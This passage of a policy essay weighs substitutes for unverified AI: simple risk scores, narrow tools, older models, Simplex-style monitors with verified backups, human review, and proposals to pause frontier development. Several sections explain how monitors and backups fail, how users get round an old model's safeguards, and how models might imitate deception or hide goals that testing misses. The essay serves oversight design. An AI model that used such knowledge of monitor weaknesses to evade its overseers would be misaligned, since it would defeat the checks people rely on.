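| 6 (equivant's count of inputs) | 6% |
| 3 (age, sex and prior offences) | 3% |

Many errors would not change the score much, so the 73% figure greatly overstates how often COMPAS misjudges someone because of a typing mistake. Simpler forms are still less prone to error, and they spare people intrusive questions, such as whether their mother was ever arrested.

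Rudin and colleagues do not recommend that courts use the three rules. The first rule predicts an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, whatever his record, and the third makes the same prediction for a 70-year-old with four old offences as for a 25-year-old with four recent ones. The point of an interpretable model is that anyone can see such defects and object to them. The rules also come from a single county and may not work as well elsewhere.

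If a court stopped using risk scores altogether, it would fall back on the judge's own estimate. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) asked 645 people online to predict reoffending from short descriptions of real defendants. On a balanced sample from Broward County, participants who were told after each answer whether they were right predicted correctly 64% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS and 68% for the researchers' own logistic regression. On three other sets of cases, people did worse than the formulas.

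In one of these sets, from a southwestern state, 9% of the people later returned to prison. Lin and colleagues gave participants fuller descriptions of the defendants. The half that participants rated riskiest included 58% of those who returned, hardly better than the 50% expected from choosing at random. The riskiest half according to an existing checklist included 74%, and the riskiest half according to the regression included 80%. The participants were not judges, who have experience and can question the defendant. But judges seldom learn how their predictions turned out, and people did especially badly without that feedback. A regulator who withdraws an unverified score should replace it with a simpler one if possible, because a person working alone may well predict worse.

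### How far the claim holds

Noise may explain why simple models do so well at predicting crime. If an outcome depends heavily on luck or unrecorded facts, many different models will reach nearly the same accuracy, because none of them can predict the random part. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) argues that when there are so many good models, at least one is probably simple. For example, the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition to explain black-box lending models, believing that no accurate interpretable model existed for its data. A single decision tree was right about 72% of the time, comparable to the best black boxes.

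The same theory suggests that simple models will struggle with problems that have little noise. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) warns that such problems may not have as many good models. Identifying a cat in a photograph is one such problem, unlike predicting whether a defendant will be arrested, which depends partly on chance.

Medical predictions mostly fit this pattern. *Machine Learning Prediction of Incident Hypertension in Australian Men* compared logistic regression with three more complex methods and found that they performed almost identically. It also cites a review of 71 studies in which machine learning had no advantage over logistic regression in the comparisons least prone to bias. For stroke patients, *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* looked at models that predict when removing a clot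 will not help. The measure was again AUROC, which here is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a patient with the bad outcome than to one without it. Regression models averaged 0.83 (range 0.78 to 0.87), and machine-learning models averaged 0.81 (range 0.65 to 0.98). These averages come from different groups of patients, so the small difference means little. The wide range for machine learning matters more, because a hospital that bought a complex model could get a very good one or a very bad one.

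Heart surgery is an exception. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes a pooled analysis of 15 studies in which machine learning scored 0.88 at predicting deaths and logistic regression scored 0.81. The analysts used the best machine-learning model from each study, which favours machine learning. In a later study of 227,087 British patients, the complex models scored about 0.834 and the standard risk score, EuroSCORE II, scored about 0.817. If each patient who died were paired with one who survived, the complex models would correctly give the higher risk to the patient who died in about 17 more pairs per 1,000. Their estimates also drifted less over time. These are real advantages, but a surgeon might reasonably give them up for a score that both surgeon and patient can follow.

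Complex models have improved since Rudin first made her case. Rudin, Chen and colleagues wrote in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) that neural networks generally have no advantage on data in tables. But *TabArena* (2025), a comparison of 16 models on 51 datasets, found that newer neural networks matched or outperformed boosted decision trees, which had long been the leading method. Some of the strongest are foundation models for tables, which learn from many datasets in advance and can then make predictions about a new one with little or no further training.

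*TabBioMed* (2026) found at least one foundation model among the top five of 21 models on 88 of 94 biomedical datasets. But even the model with the best average rank placed about eighth on average, and it came last on at least one dataset. Across 142 datasets, *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) found that foundation models do best on small and medium-sized tables when new cases resemble old ones, and that older methods match or beat them elsewhere. This limit matters to regulators because courts and hospitals often apply a model to people who differ from those it learned from.

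These rankings don't show how much accuracy a simpler model would lose. In *XNNTab* (2025), where a perfect score is 1, logistic regression scored 0.782 on one dataset and boosted trees scored 0.815. On another dataset, logistic regression scored 0.476 and boosted trees scored 0.942. A regulator who saw only the first result would think logistic regression was a good substitute, but it would be a poor one on the second dataset. A decision tree, which is also a simple model, scored 0.844 there, so choosing a better simple method would close much of the gap but not all of it.

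A model that researchers class as interpretable can still be hard to understand. Additive models use a separate graph for each input, or for each pair of inputs, and add up the values. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, points out that these graphs can be so jagged that a practitioner can't check them against what experts know. Koike's alternative uses 15 smooth hills and valleys, each depending on at most two inputs. In predicting bicycle hire, its typical error was 66, against 100 for a standard model with one graph per input and 49 for the best model with jagged two-input graphs. In this test, the model that people could inspect was less accurate than the best of the other "interpretable" models.

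The evidence supports Rudin's narrower claim that complex models often have no useful advantage in predicting noisy human outcomes from tabular data, but not her stronger suggestion that we generally don't have to choose between accuracy and interpretability. This favours her reporting rule over an outright ban on black boxes, because someone has to measure the accuracy gap between complex and simple models for each task.

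### Reading mammograms

A single pixel means little by itself, so no short list of rules is enough to read a mammogram. In Sweden, two radiologists normally examine each one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this standard method or screening with AI. In the AI group, a neural network gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the low-risk mammograms, and two read the high-risk ones.

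Radiologists using AI found 338 cancers at screening, while those without it found 262 in a group of almost the same size. To see what each method had missed, the researchers counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. There were 82 with AI and 93 without. Screening with AI detected 338 of 420 known cancers (80.5%), compared with 262 of 355 (73.8%) without it. False alarms were no more common with AI.

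Interval cancers were 12% less common in the AI group, but this difference was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. This uncertainty matters because screening can find slow-growing cancers that would never have harmed the woman, and finding more of those raises the detection rate without helping anyone. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its detection rate would still have been about 78%. Most of the improvement comes from extra cancers found at screening, and the trial can't yet show how many of those were dangerous. It does show fairly convincingly that AI-supported screening is not much worse than the standard method, which is what the researchers designed it to test.

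This is the best evidence against a general preference for simpler methods. Nobody can trace how the network reaches its scores, but a large randomised trial measured the results when radiologists used it. A regulator who insisted on an interpretable method would have sent every mammogram back to two radiologists, who found fewer cancers. The radiologists would also have needed far more time, since AI cut the reading workload by 44% in earlier results from the trial.

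Rudin and colleagues accept that neural networks have the advantage on images, but argue that researchers can make them partly interpretable without losing accuracy. Such a network might show a doctor similar earlier cases, and the doctor could then judge whether the comparison makes sense. The Swedish trial does not test this argument, because it compared AI with radiologists, not with such a network. But seeing the comparisons mainly helps the doctor check individual answers, and a regulator would still need a trial to find out how often the network fails.

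People can also become a worse fallback once they rely on AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied Polish doctors who had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. In colonoscopies done without AI, these doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in the patients may explain part of the drop. A hospital that plans to fall back on its doctors should still have them practise without AI.

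### Narrow tools in place of general-purpose models

A trial could test an AI mammogram reader because it does only one task. Some proposals would deal with general-purpose models by building more narrow systems like this. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the danger comes from combining high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. A developer can leave out at least one and still build something very useful. A driverless car is autonomous but narrow. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is highly capable in one field and takes no actions of its own.

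AlphaFold is no more interpretable than other large neural networks. But biologists can compare its predictions with measured structures, and a wrong prediction has no effect until someone acts on it.

Narrow tools can only handle tasks that somebody has foreseen and built a tool for. A hospital could buy one tool for scans, another for letters and a third for appointments, but it would have nothing for an unusual request. Much of the value of a general-purpose model comes from handling such requests.

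### An AI that answers but does not act

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and colleagues (2025) want AI that is general but not autonomous. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes a "Scientist AI" with two parts. The first produces theories that could explain the available data and estimates how probable each one is. The second uses all of these theories to answer questions. If asked whether a new drug will damage the liver, it would give a probability that reflects any disagreement between plausible theories.

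Ordinary language models learn to imitate what people write, and Bengio and colleagues worry that this teaches them to imitate people's goals and deceptions too. Scientist AI would treat a sentence in its data as something somebody wrote, possibly but not necessarily because it is true. Its training would reward accurate probabilities, not success at changing the world.

The 2025 paper is a research plan, so it does not give regulators enough basis to order anyone to switch to such a system. The system's safety would also be hard to verify. Its design gives reasons to expect fewer unintended goals than in today's models, but good answers in testing would not prove that the trained network had none.

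### Hybrids with guaranteed parts

Before neural networks became dominant, programmers wrote most AI systems as explicit rules. Carchidi argues that these older systems can still guarantee correct results within a narrow domain, which learned models cannot. In tests from 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of ordinary block-stacking puzzles, but only about 24% of those that needed at least 20 steps. Fast Downward, a rule-based planner, solved all of them at a fraction of the cost.

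Current models plan much better than o1-preview did, so its low score is no longer very informative. The guarantee is the more lasting difference. But Fast Downward cannot plan until someone has described the blocks and the permitted moves in a formal language, and it cannot solve problems outside that domain.

Carchidi therefore recommends hybrids, known as neuro-symbolic AI, and wants the US government to coordinate $1.5 billion of research on them over five years. One example is AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. Its language model suggests extra points and lines to draw in a geometry problem, and a rule-based program derives the proof. A bad suggestion wastes time but cannot lead to a false proof, so nobody needs to verify the language model.

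This works because geometry has complete rules. Hybrids should also suit other tasks where a program can check the whole answer, such as making a timetable with fixed constraints. They help much less in a medical conversation, because nobody can write exact rules for a good answer. Carchidi quotes a National Academies report as saying that the gap between 95% and 99.99999999% reliability is "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone". Adding rules closes that gap only for the part of the task the rules cover.

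### Keeping an older model in service

The easiest substitute for a new frontier model is the previous one. Developers already have it, users know how to use it, and it does most of the same things. The switch can be automatic, as when Anthropic sends some flagged requests from Fable 5.2 to older models.

If people have used an older model for a year in millions of tasks, its record is far better evidence about its ordinary errors than a few weeks of pre-release testing is about a new model's. The older model may also be too weak to help much with a biological weapon, and tests can show this fairly well. The new model's developer has to rely on safeguards instead.

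Both advantages shrink over time, though. Users find new ways round an old model's safeguards, and connecting it to better tools can make it more capable than it was when evaluators tested it. Falling back also becomes less useful as each generation becomes more dangerous. If the previous model could already help people make weapons, the regulator has to go back two or three generations, and customers lose more. Products built around the newest model may also break on an older one, so a fallback that nobody has tried recently may not work when the regulator calls for it.

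### Will users turn tools back into agents?

The independent writer Gwern Branwen made the classic objection to passive tools in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). A tool that recommends trades must wait for a person to approve each one, so a rival that trades by itself will be faster and cheaper. Acting also helps a system learn, because it can choose which experiments to run or which documents to read. People who want good results will therefore keep giving their tools more freedom.

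The market has largely moved from tools to agents, as Branwen predicted. ChatGPT answered questions when it appeared in 2022, and four years later Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 as an agent. Turning a tool into an agent can also be technically easy. Anyone with access to a capable question-answering system can write a short program that prompts it for the best next action, carries out that action, feeds back the result and repeats. Even a completely passive Scientist AI could become the planning part of an agent this way.

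This objection is strong against relying on developers' or customers' restraint, but weaker against a legal requirement, because regulators often stop companies from automating work even when it would save them money. Airlines would save a lot by flying without pilots, but aviation authorities do not allow it. Such a rule works when inspectors can visit a licensed operator, such as an airline, a bank or a hospital. It works much less well against a person running a downloaded model at home. Regulators who want AI to remain a tool therefore have to control both the model itself and the permissions that operators give it, such as access to payments or to running software.

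### What switching costs for different tasks

| Task | Best available substitute | What people lose |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating risk for bail, loans or common diseases | A points table, rule list or regression | Usually little accuracy, if someone has tested it on local data |
| Predicting deaths after heart surgery | A standard risk score | A small, measurable amount of accuracy |
| Making plans or timetables under exact rules | A rule-based planner | Flexibility, and the time needed to write the rules |
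| Reading mammograms | A second radiologist | Some detected cancers and a great deal of staff time |
| Writing software or researching a legal question | A person, perhaps with an older model | Speed and money, and sometimes quality |
| Running hundreds of agents on one project for days | Nothing that works at the same speed and scale | Most of what the system was for |

For the first three tasks, a regulator can reasonably require the simpler system by default and make the seller of a complex one show what it adds. This rule sacrifices little, and the regulator can easily reverse a mistaken decision once someone produces a good comparison.

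Mammography calls for the opposite default. A substitute exists, but it finds fewer cancers, and delaying the use of AI could lead to deaths if the additional cancers it finds are dangerous. A black-box system that has succeeded in a large randomised trial has better evidence behind it than many interpretable methods that might replace it. Other image-reading systems have not had such a trial, and their makers should not cite another system's results as evidence for their own.

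Software and legal research fall in between, because people did this work before AI and can do it again. How hard it is to go back depends on how quickly those people are needed and how many are still available. A law firm could manage for a week without its model, but a company that has replaced most of its programmers might not.

No simpler system can take over the largest agent projects, and a team of people would need months to do what the agents finish in days. A regulator that requires a simpler system for such a project is in practice refusing to permit it. The regulator would do better to refuse openly, or to look for limits under which the unverified system can keep working.

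## Can an unverified system be used safely with a simpler one standing by?

In runtime assurance, engineers let an unverified system run a machine, monitor it, and hand control to a simpler, trusted system before it crosses a safety limit. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, compare this to driving lessons, where learners can practise on public roads because the instructor has a second set of brakes.

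### How the Simplex design works

The best-known form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture, which has three parts. The main controller does the job well but is unverified, and it may be a neural network. The backup controller does something much simpler, such as braking, and engineers have verified that it works from a known range of situations. A monitor repeatedly checks the machine's state and, when necessary, switches to the backup while the backup can still prevent an accident.

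The monitor has to switch to the backup before the system reaches a situation from which the backup can't recover. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash.

For braking, the calculation is short. A vehicle moving at speed v that brakes at a constant rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, the formula that Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, apply to a small rover. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and its backup controller brakes at 5 m/s². It needs

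20² / (2 × 5) = 40 m

If the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, the car covers 2 m between checks. With 41 m to go, the car could still stop, but if the monitor did nothing, only 39 m would remain at the next check, which is too short. The monitor must therefore switch to the simpler system once the distance is down to 42 m, if the car does not speed up between checks. If the main controller could accelerate at 3 m/s² during that interval, the threshold would be about 43.2 m.

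This calculation doesn't depend on how the main controller works. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the proof gets no harder when the main controller becomes more complex, and that engineers don't have to repeat it when they change that controller. This is attractive to a regulator, who could examine the brakes and the monitor once instead of examining a neural network after every update. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the main controller.

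The proof depends on the numbers being right. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 50 m to stop. If the backup takes over 42 m from the obstacle, the car hits it at 8 m/s, or 29 km/h. Engineers can assume 4 m/s² from the start and have the backup take over at 52 m, but then it will often intervene unnecessarily on dry roads, which makes the car less useful.

### Tests on aircraft and vehicles

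F-16 fighter jets began carrying an automatic ground-collision system in 2014, with the human pilot as the main controller. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out over Arizona during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed three times for the student to recover. The system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

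One rescue does not establish a failure rate, but it shows that an automatic backup can sometimes intervene when a human supervisor can't. The instructor understood the danger but had no way to act on it. The case also suits runtime assurance unusually well, because pulling up is nearly always the right response when an aircraft is about to hit the ground.

It is harder to write a verified backup for a group of aircraft that have to avoid one another. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, found a way to do without one. Their design works like this:

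1. The main controller proposes its next command.
2. The backup produces a complete plan that starts with this command and ends in a state that will stay safe indefinitely.
3. The monitor simulates the plan. If it is safe throughout, the monitor stores it and carries out the first command.
4. If the plan is unsafe, or the simulation takes too long, the aircraft continue with the last stored plan.

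The aircraft start with a safe plan, which is to fly in circles. The monitor replaces a safe plan only with another that it has checked, so the aircraft always have a safe plan, however badly both controllers perform.

Mehmood and colleagues tested this arrangement on simulated F-16s spaced around a circle and flying towards its centre. The main controller sent every aircraft straight across, which would have caused a collision in the middle. The backup used neural networks adapted from a collision-avoidance system that engineers had mostly analysed with two aircraft. The monitor required the aircraft to stay at least 1,500 feet apart.

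| Number of aircraft | Closest approach with the neural networks alone | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

With four aircraft, the networks alone were also safe, but they turned the aircraft much further off course than necessary. The new design let the aircraft fly closer to their intended routes.

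These results are impressive for two unreliable controllers, but they come from a simulation in which the monitor had an accurate model of the aircraft. The proof also assumes that the monitor has no errors. In a separate test with seven simulated robots, the researchers allowed for sensor errors of a limited size, and calculating every position the robots might reach took about 1.5 milliseconds. A monitor can therefore handle some uncertainty, as long as the real errors stay within the limits its designers chose.

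Researchers have begun to test the method on real vehicles, though mostly small ones. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) combined a learned controller with a conventional one for a delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its path. In simulation, the robot stayed safe and performed about as well as leading methods, and preliminary field tests supported this. But its top speed was 1 m/s, so it could stop almost at once. Musau and colleagues used one-tenth-scale racing cars. They built their monitor on the assumption that an opposing car would briefly keep its speed and direction, which is usually reasonable but fails if the other car swerves.

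Phan and colleagues found that a backup can also affect what a learned controller learns. They trained neural networks to balance an inverted pendulum, which falls over without constant correction. In one version, the backup replaced each dangerous action with a safe one, and the network learned from the replacement. In all 1,000 test runs after training, these networks produced an action from which the backup could not guarantee recovery. Networks that received a penalty for dangerous actions produced none. If engineers correct a controller's mistakes without penalizing them, it may keep making them, and the system then relies on the backup far more than engineers could tell from its accident record.

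A regulator should therefore ask how often the backup intervenes. Bloomfield and Rushby would also track smaller violations, such as a car passing within a metre of a pedestrian. If these become common, something is wrong with the car or the argument for its safety, and engineers can act before anyone gets hurt.

### Monitors that cannot see

The braking example assumes that the monitor has the distance to the obstacle. A real car must first recognise the obstacle, usually with a neural network. If the network doesn't detect a pedestrian until the car is 30 m away, the car will still hit that person at 10 m/s, even if the backup works perfectly.

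In March 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software classified her first as a vehicle, then as "other", and then switched between labels, including "bicycle" and "unknown". It never worked out where she was going, so a monitor using the same information would have had no path to check.

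Bloomfield and Rushby therefore separate guards that rely on learned perception from those that don't. A drone that must stay inside a set block of airspace can have a guard of the second, more reliable kind, because ordinary navigation equipment shows where the drone is and an ordinary guidance system can bring it back. A robot can work inside a similar "virtual cage". Engineers can verify these guards in the traditional way, even if a neural network is flying the drone.

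For cars, the available guards that don't use AI are rather crude. Radar-triggered emergency braking can prevent some collisions, but it doesn't address every hazard. Bloomfield and Rushby cite American Automobile Association tests in which existing emergency braking systems gave some protection against running into the car ahead, but none against side-on crashes at intersections. Some of those systems also use learned perception.

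Two different AI systems can check each other, but it is hard to say how much this helps. If each fails once in 10,000 uses and their failures are independent, both will fail at the same time once in 100 million uses. But a strange scene may cause both to fail, and no feasible test can confirm that their failures are independent. Bloomfield and Rushby would use a second AI system only as a middle layer, to make emergency braking less frequent, and would rely on the conventional brakes for the final guarantee. Similarly, in nuclear plants, one system is meant to keep the reactor within limits so that the verified shutdown system rarely has to act.

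A regulator can sometimes avoid the perception problem by changing the system's task. For example, a driverless shuttle bus that runs on its own track doesn't need to recognise cyclists. The bus is less useful this way, but engineers can verify its guard.

### Limits that are hard to write and switches that come too often

"Stop before the obstacle" is easy to turn into a formula, but "don't get in the way of an ambulance" is much harder. The car would have to recognise the ambulance, predict its route and choose somewhere to go, which a simple distance limit can't cover. A monitor enforces only the limits that somebody has written down, so a car can satisfy them all and still cause harm.

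*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a Simplex layer around cars and drones that use large pretrained models. The models would help describe the scene and suggest plans, but would not control the vehicle directly. The unsolved problems it lists include writing specifications and the gap between a computer's description of a scene and the scene itself. The paper is a research agenda, so it is evidence of where specialists think the difficulties are, not of solutions.

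Switching can itself be dangerous. Two controllers may each keep a robot steady but make it swing from side to side if control passes rapidly between them. Jäger and colleagues require the backup to stay in charge for a minimum time before the learned controller can return. Phan and colleagues simulate what the learned controller would do next and return control to it only if that would not soon trigger another switch. They used this rule for an artificial pancreas, a device that doses insulin for people with diabetes. Patients still need insulin while the backup is in charge, so the backup can't just turn the device off.

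An intervention at the wrong moment can also be worse than none, as it was with MCAS on the 737 MAX and with the Cruise car that pulled over after its collision. Runtime assurance adds parts that can fail, and the manufacturer has to show that they are safe too.

### When hundreds of cars need help at once

Waymo's driverless cars stop and ask remote staff for help when they are unsure. This worked well enough until December 20, 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes ask a person to confirm. That day they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, and the surge in requests created a backlog.

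*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing to a state regulator, reports that Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They stopped for more than two minutes 1,593 times, an average of about two stops per car. In 96% of cases, the car eventually moved on without anyone having to retrieve it.

In the other cases, people still had to move as many as 64 cars by hand. One stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked firefighters on their way to a fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent most of the two hours and 36 minutes of calls on hold. The city accepts that it can't use its records to fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout.

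Stopping is safe for one car on a quiet street when its software can't handle a situation, but hundreds of cars stopping at once can block the routes that emergency services need. The engineer Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

The fallback failed because the cars all needed it at the same time. Suppose 800 cars each ask for help once an hour, and each answer takes 30 seconds. Seven people can barely keep up. If a blackout makes every car ask ten times an hour, the company needs 67 people. A blackout can also disable the fallback directly. The actual blackout knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic lights, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

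Waymo has since changed its software so that it can tell the whole fleet about an outage. The cars then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals, a Waymo director said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This should prevent the same backlog, but it removes a human check that Waymo had introduced out of caution. The 7,000 crossings are decent evidence that the cars can manage alone. But even if none of them went wrong and all were independent, they would only support the claim that the cars fail less than about once in 2,300 crossings.

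A better test of the fallback would be a drill in which most of the fleet needs remote help at once. Koopman says in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should require proof that the cars would cope with an earthquake. San Francisco wants state regulators to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size, and joint exercises to test them. The city would also need better information from Waymo, which declined at a hearing in March 2026 to give its ratio of remote staff to cars, according to the county transportation authority, SFCTA.

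### People as the fallback

For decisions that take minutes or days, a person can review each result before it takes effect. Stanovsky and colleagues, who showed how small changes in wording alter safety scores, propose two tiers of regulation built around such review. High-risk uses, such as medical diagnosis, driverless cars and legal decisions, would require human oversight, and auditors would examine the system's real outputs instead of its test scores. Lower-risk uses, such as summarising text or generating images, would need only clear warnings to users.

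The proposal is practical because officials would classify uses and wouldn't have to understand each new model. But the tiers are less distinct than they look, because summarizing a news article is low-risk, while a summary of a patient's records that leaves out an allergy could be fatal. Driverless cars fit poorly in the higher tier because a remote reviewer cannot approve every steering movement.

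Human review also reduces errors less than people might expect. If an AI system is wrong once in 1,000 cases and the reviewer catches 90% of its errors, an error gets through once in 10,000 cases. If the reviewer catches half, an error gets through once in 2,000. To lower the rate to one in a billion, the reviewer could miss only one error in a million. Because the system is nearly always right, the reviewer may approve hundreds of correct answers in a row before a wrong one appears.

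Bloomfield and Rushby say that people in this position typically either ignore the automation or trust it completely, a pattern known as automation bias. Stanovsky and colleagues also worry that reviewers could become a "rubber stamp" and want research on interfaces that keep experts engaged. Neither paper measures how many errors reviewers miss, so how large the problem is for current AI remains uncertain. An employer could measure it by planting known errors among the cases and counting how many the reviewers find.

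A reviewer who pays attention can still misunderstand the situation. In January 1989, a fan blade broke in the left engine of a Boeing 737-400 over England, and smoke entered the cabin. The pilots knew older 737s, in which the cabin air came from the right engine, so they blamed that engine and shut it down. The damaged left engine later failed, and 47 people died. Several instruments had correctly shown which engine was faulty. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that an AI assistant would have to work out what the pilot wrongly believes and direct attention to the evidence against it, which is much harder than displaying the right answer.

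Skills may also fade, as they may have among the Polish colonoscopy doctors. If that effect is real, human review weakens the longer people rely on AI, so an assessment made when a hospital first installs the system will be too optimistic. Regular practice without AI would also show whether skills are declining.

Human review is therefore a reasonable safeguard when the AI is already fairly reliable, the reviewer has time and independent information, and someone measures the reviewer's performance, but merely requiring a person to sign off on each decision is not enough.

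### Why the method weakens for general-purpose models

A car can stop, an aircraft can circle, and a spacecraft can stay in a safe orbit, but a general-purpose model has no single safe fallback that suits all its uses. If an AI agent is moving a hospital's records to a new system, stopping halfway may leave some patients with two records and others with none. The agent may also have sent messages that nobody can take back. A backup would have to finish or undo the work, which for an open-ended job could be nearly as hard as doing the job itself.

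A chatbot has a simple fallback, which is to refuse to answer, but it is hard to determine when it should refuse. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a request to rewrite some text. The user may be a non-native speaker improving a letter or a student hiding plagiarism, and the request could be worded identically in both cases. To distinguish them, the monitor would need information that isn't in the conversation. In practice, developers use another learned model as the monitor, and nobody has verified that model either.

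The monitor also has no equivalent of the braking formula, because engineers can't calculate what people will do with a piece of advice the way they can calculate where a car will be in a tenth of a second. They can build a monitor from failures they have already seen, but this works well only if a few faults cause most of the failures.

In an example from Koopman, one system has 100 serious faults, each causing a failure once in 100 million uses. Another has 100,000 faults, each causing a failure once in 100 billion uses. Both systems fail about once in a million uses. After a billion uses, engineers will have seen practically all the faults in the first system but only 1% of those in the second. If general-purpose models resemble the second system, their developers can keep fixing faults for years without making serious failures much rarer.

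Bloomfield and Rushby also expect that as models improve, companies will be tempted to drop outside checks and rely on safeguards inside the model. Those safeguards use the model's own understanding of the situation, so a mistake in that understanding can cause both the model and its safeguards to fail. Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to provide connections that let customers attach independent checks designed for their own use.

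Checks on an AI system's output can be strong when a program can test that output, as in AlphaGeometry. A language model might translate a list of requirements into a formal specification and revise it until a conventional tool finds no errors. But such tools have limits. A program for testing aircraft designs, for example, may give wrong answers about an aircraft with an unusual shape.

A company that builds a product on a general-purpose model can also restore some of the conditions the Simplex design requires. A hospital could let an agent change only a copy of its records and keep using the original until staff have checked the copy. The hospital could then stop the agent safely by discarding the copy. It can arrange this because it knows what the agent is for. A developer that sells the same model for every purpose doesn't know how each customer will use it, so it can't tell a regulator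 what the safe state is or show that the model can always reach it.

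## Should the development of frontier AI be slowed or paused until its safety is shown?

If a general-purpose model has no safe state to return to, a government could stop developers from building a more capable one until they have better evidence of its safety. A pause would also address harm that limits on use miss, since a model can do damage while its developer is still testing it. The hardest part of designing a pause is deciding when it should end.

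### Four proposals to stop

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Later that year, *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposed that developers jointly stop work whenever one of their models fails a test for dangerous capabilities. In October 2025, the institute published a short statement against superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. Their one-page summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also proposes a pause on other advanced AI.

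| Proposal | What triggers it | What stops | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter (2023) | Nothing; it was to begin at once | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model | The passing of at least six months |
| Coordinated pausing (2023) | A model fails tests for dangerous capabilities | Training and release of that model, and of similar models at other companies | Proof that the developer has met set safety thresholds |
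| Statement on superintelligence (2025) | Nothing; the ban was to begin at once | Development of superintelligence | Broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely, and strong public support |
| Sanders and Casar's pause (2026) | Passage of the bill | Development of advanced AI | A working federal agency with rules and a review process |
| Sanders and Casar's ban (2026) | Passage of the bill | Superintelligence | Nothing |

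The six-month pause proposed in 2023 had an end date that was easy to check, but it could have ended without anyone learning anything about safety. None of the leading developers agreed to it.

Alaga and Schuett instead propose a pause that begins when a model fails a safety test. Its developer would stop training it, restrict access to similar models already in use, and stop publishing related research. Other developers would hear of the result, perhaps through a shared auditor, and do the same with their own similar models. Meanwhile, the first developer would isolate the failed model, guard it against theft, work out why it failed and try to make it safer.

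Tests are much more useful for deciding when to start such a pause than when to end it. They can show that a model is able to break into a computer network, but they are poor evidence that it won't, or that its safeguards will hold. Alaga and Schuett don't specify how dangerous a capability must be to trigger a pause. They cite a survey in which 93% of 51 experts agreed that developers should pause if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", but that statement is easy to agree with because it leaves "sufficiently" undefined.

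The scheme has four versions. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement, all hire the same auditor, or obey a law. Signing an agreement or sharing an auditor could break antitrust law, because competitors would be agreeing to hold back their products. This risk is a good reason to prefer a law, or at least an antitrust exemption.

The 2025 statement sets a demanding condition for ending the ban but does not specify who would judge whether scientists agree or the public approves. The condition for ending the pause in the Sanders and Casar bill is more practical, because a government can set up an agency and write rules without first solving the science. But a hostile Congress could withhold the agency's funding and leave the pause in place for years. After the pause, companies would have to submit plans before developing advanced AI and get approval before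 releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

The bill's definitions are its weak point. Sanders and Casar count a system as superintelligent if it can match people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it to do so. Frontier models arguably meet that definition today. Roll Call reports that the bill would also ban systems with "precursor" traits, including the ability to help design biological weapons and the ability to deceive people. By Anthropic's own assessment, Mythos 5.1 may already be able to help design biological weapons, and testing cannot rule out that it can deceive people.

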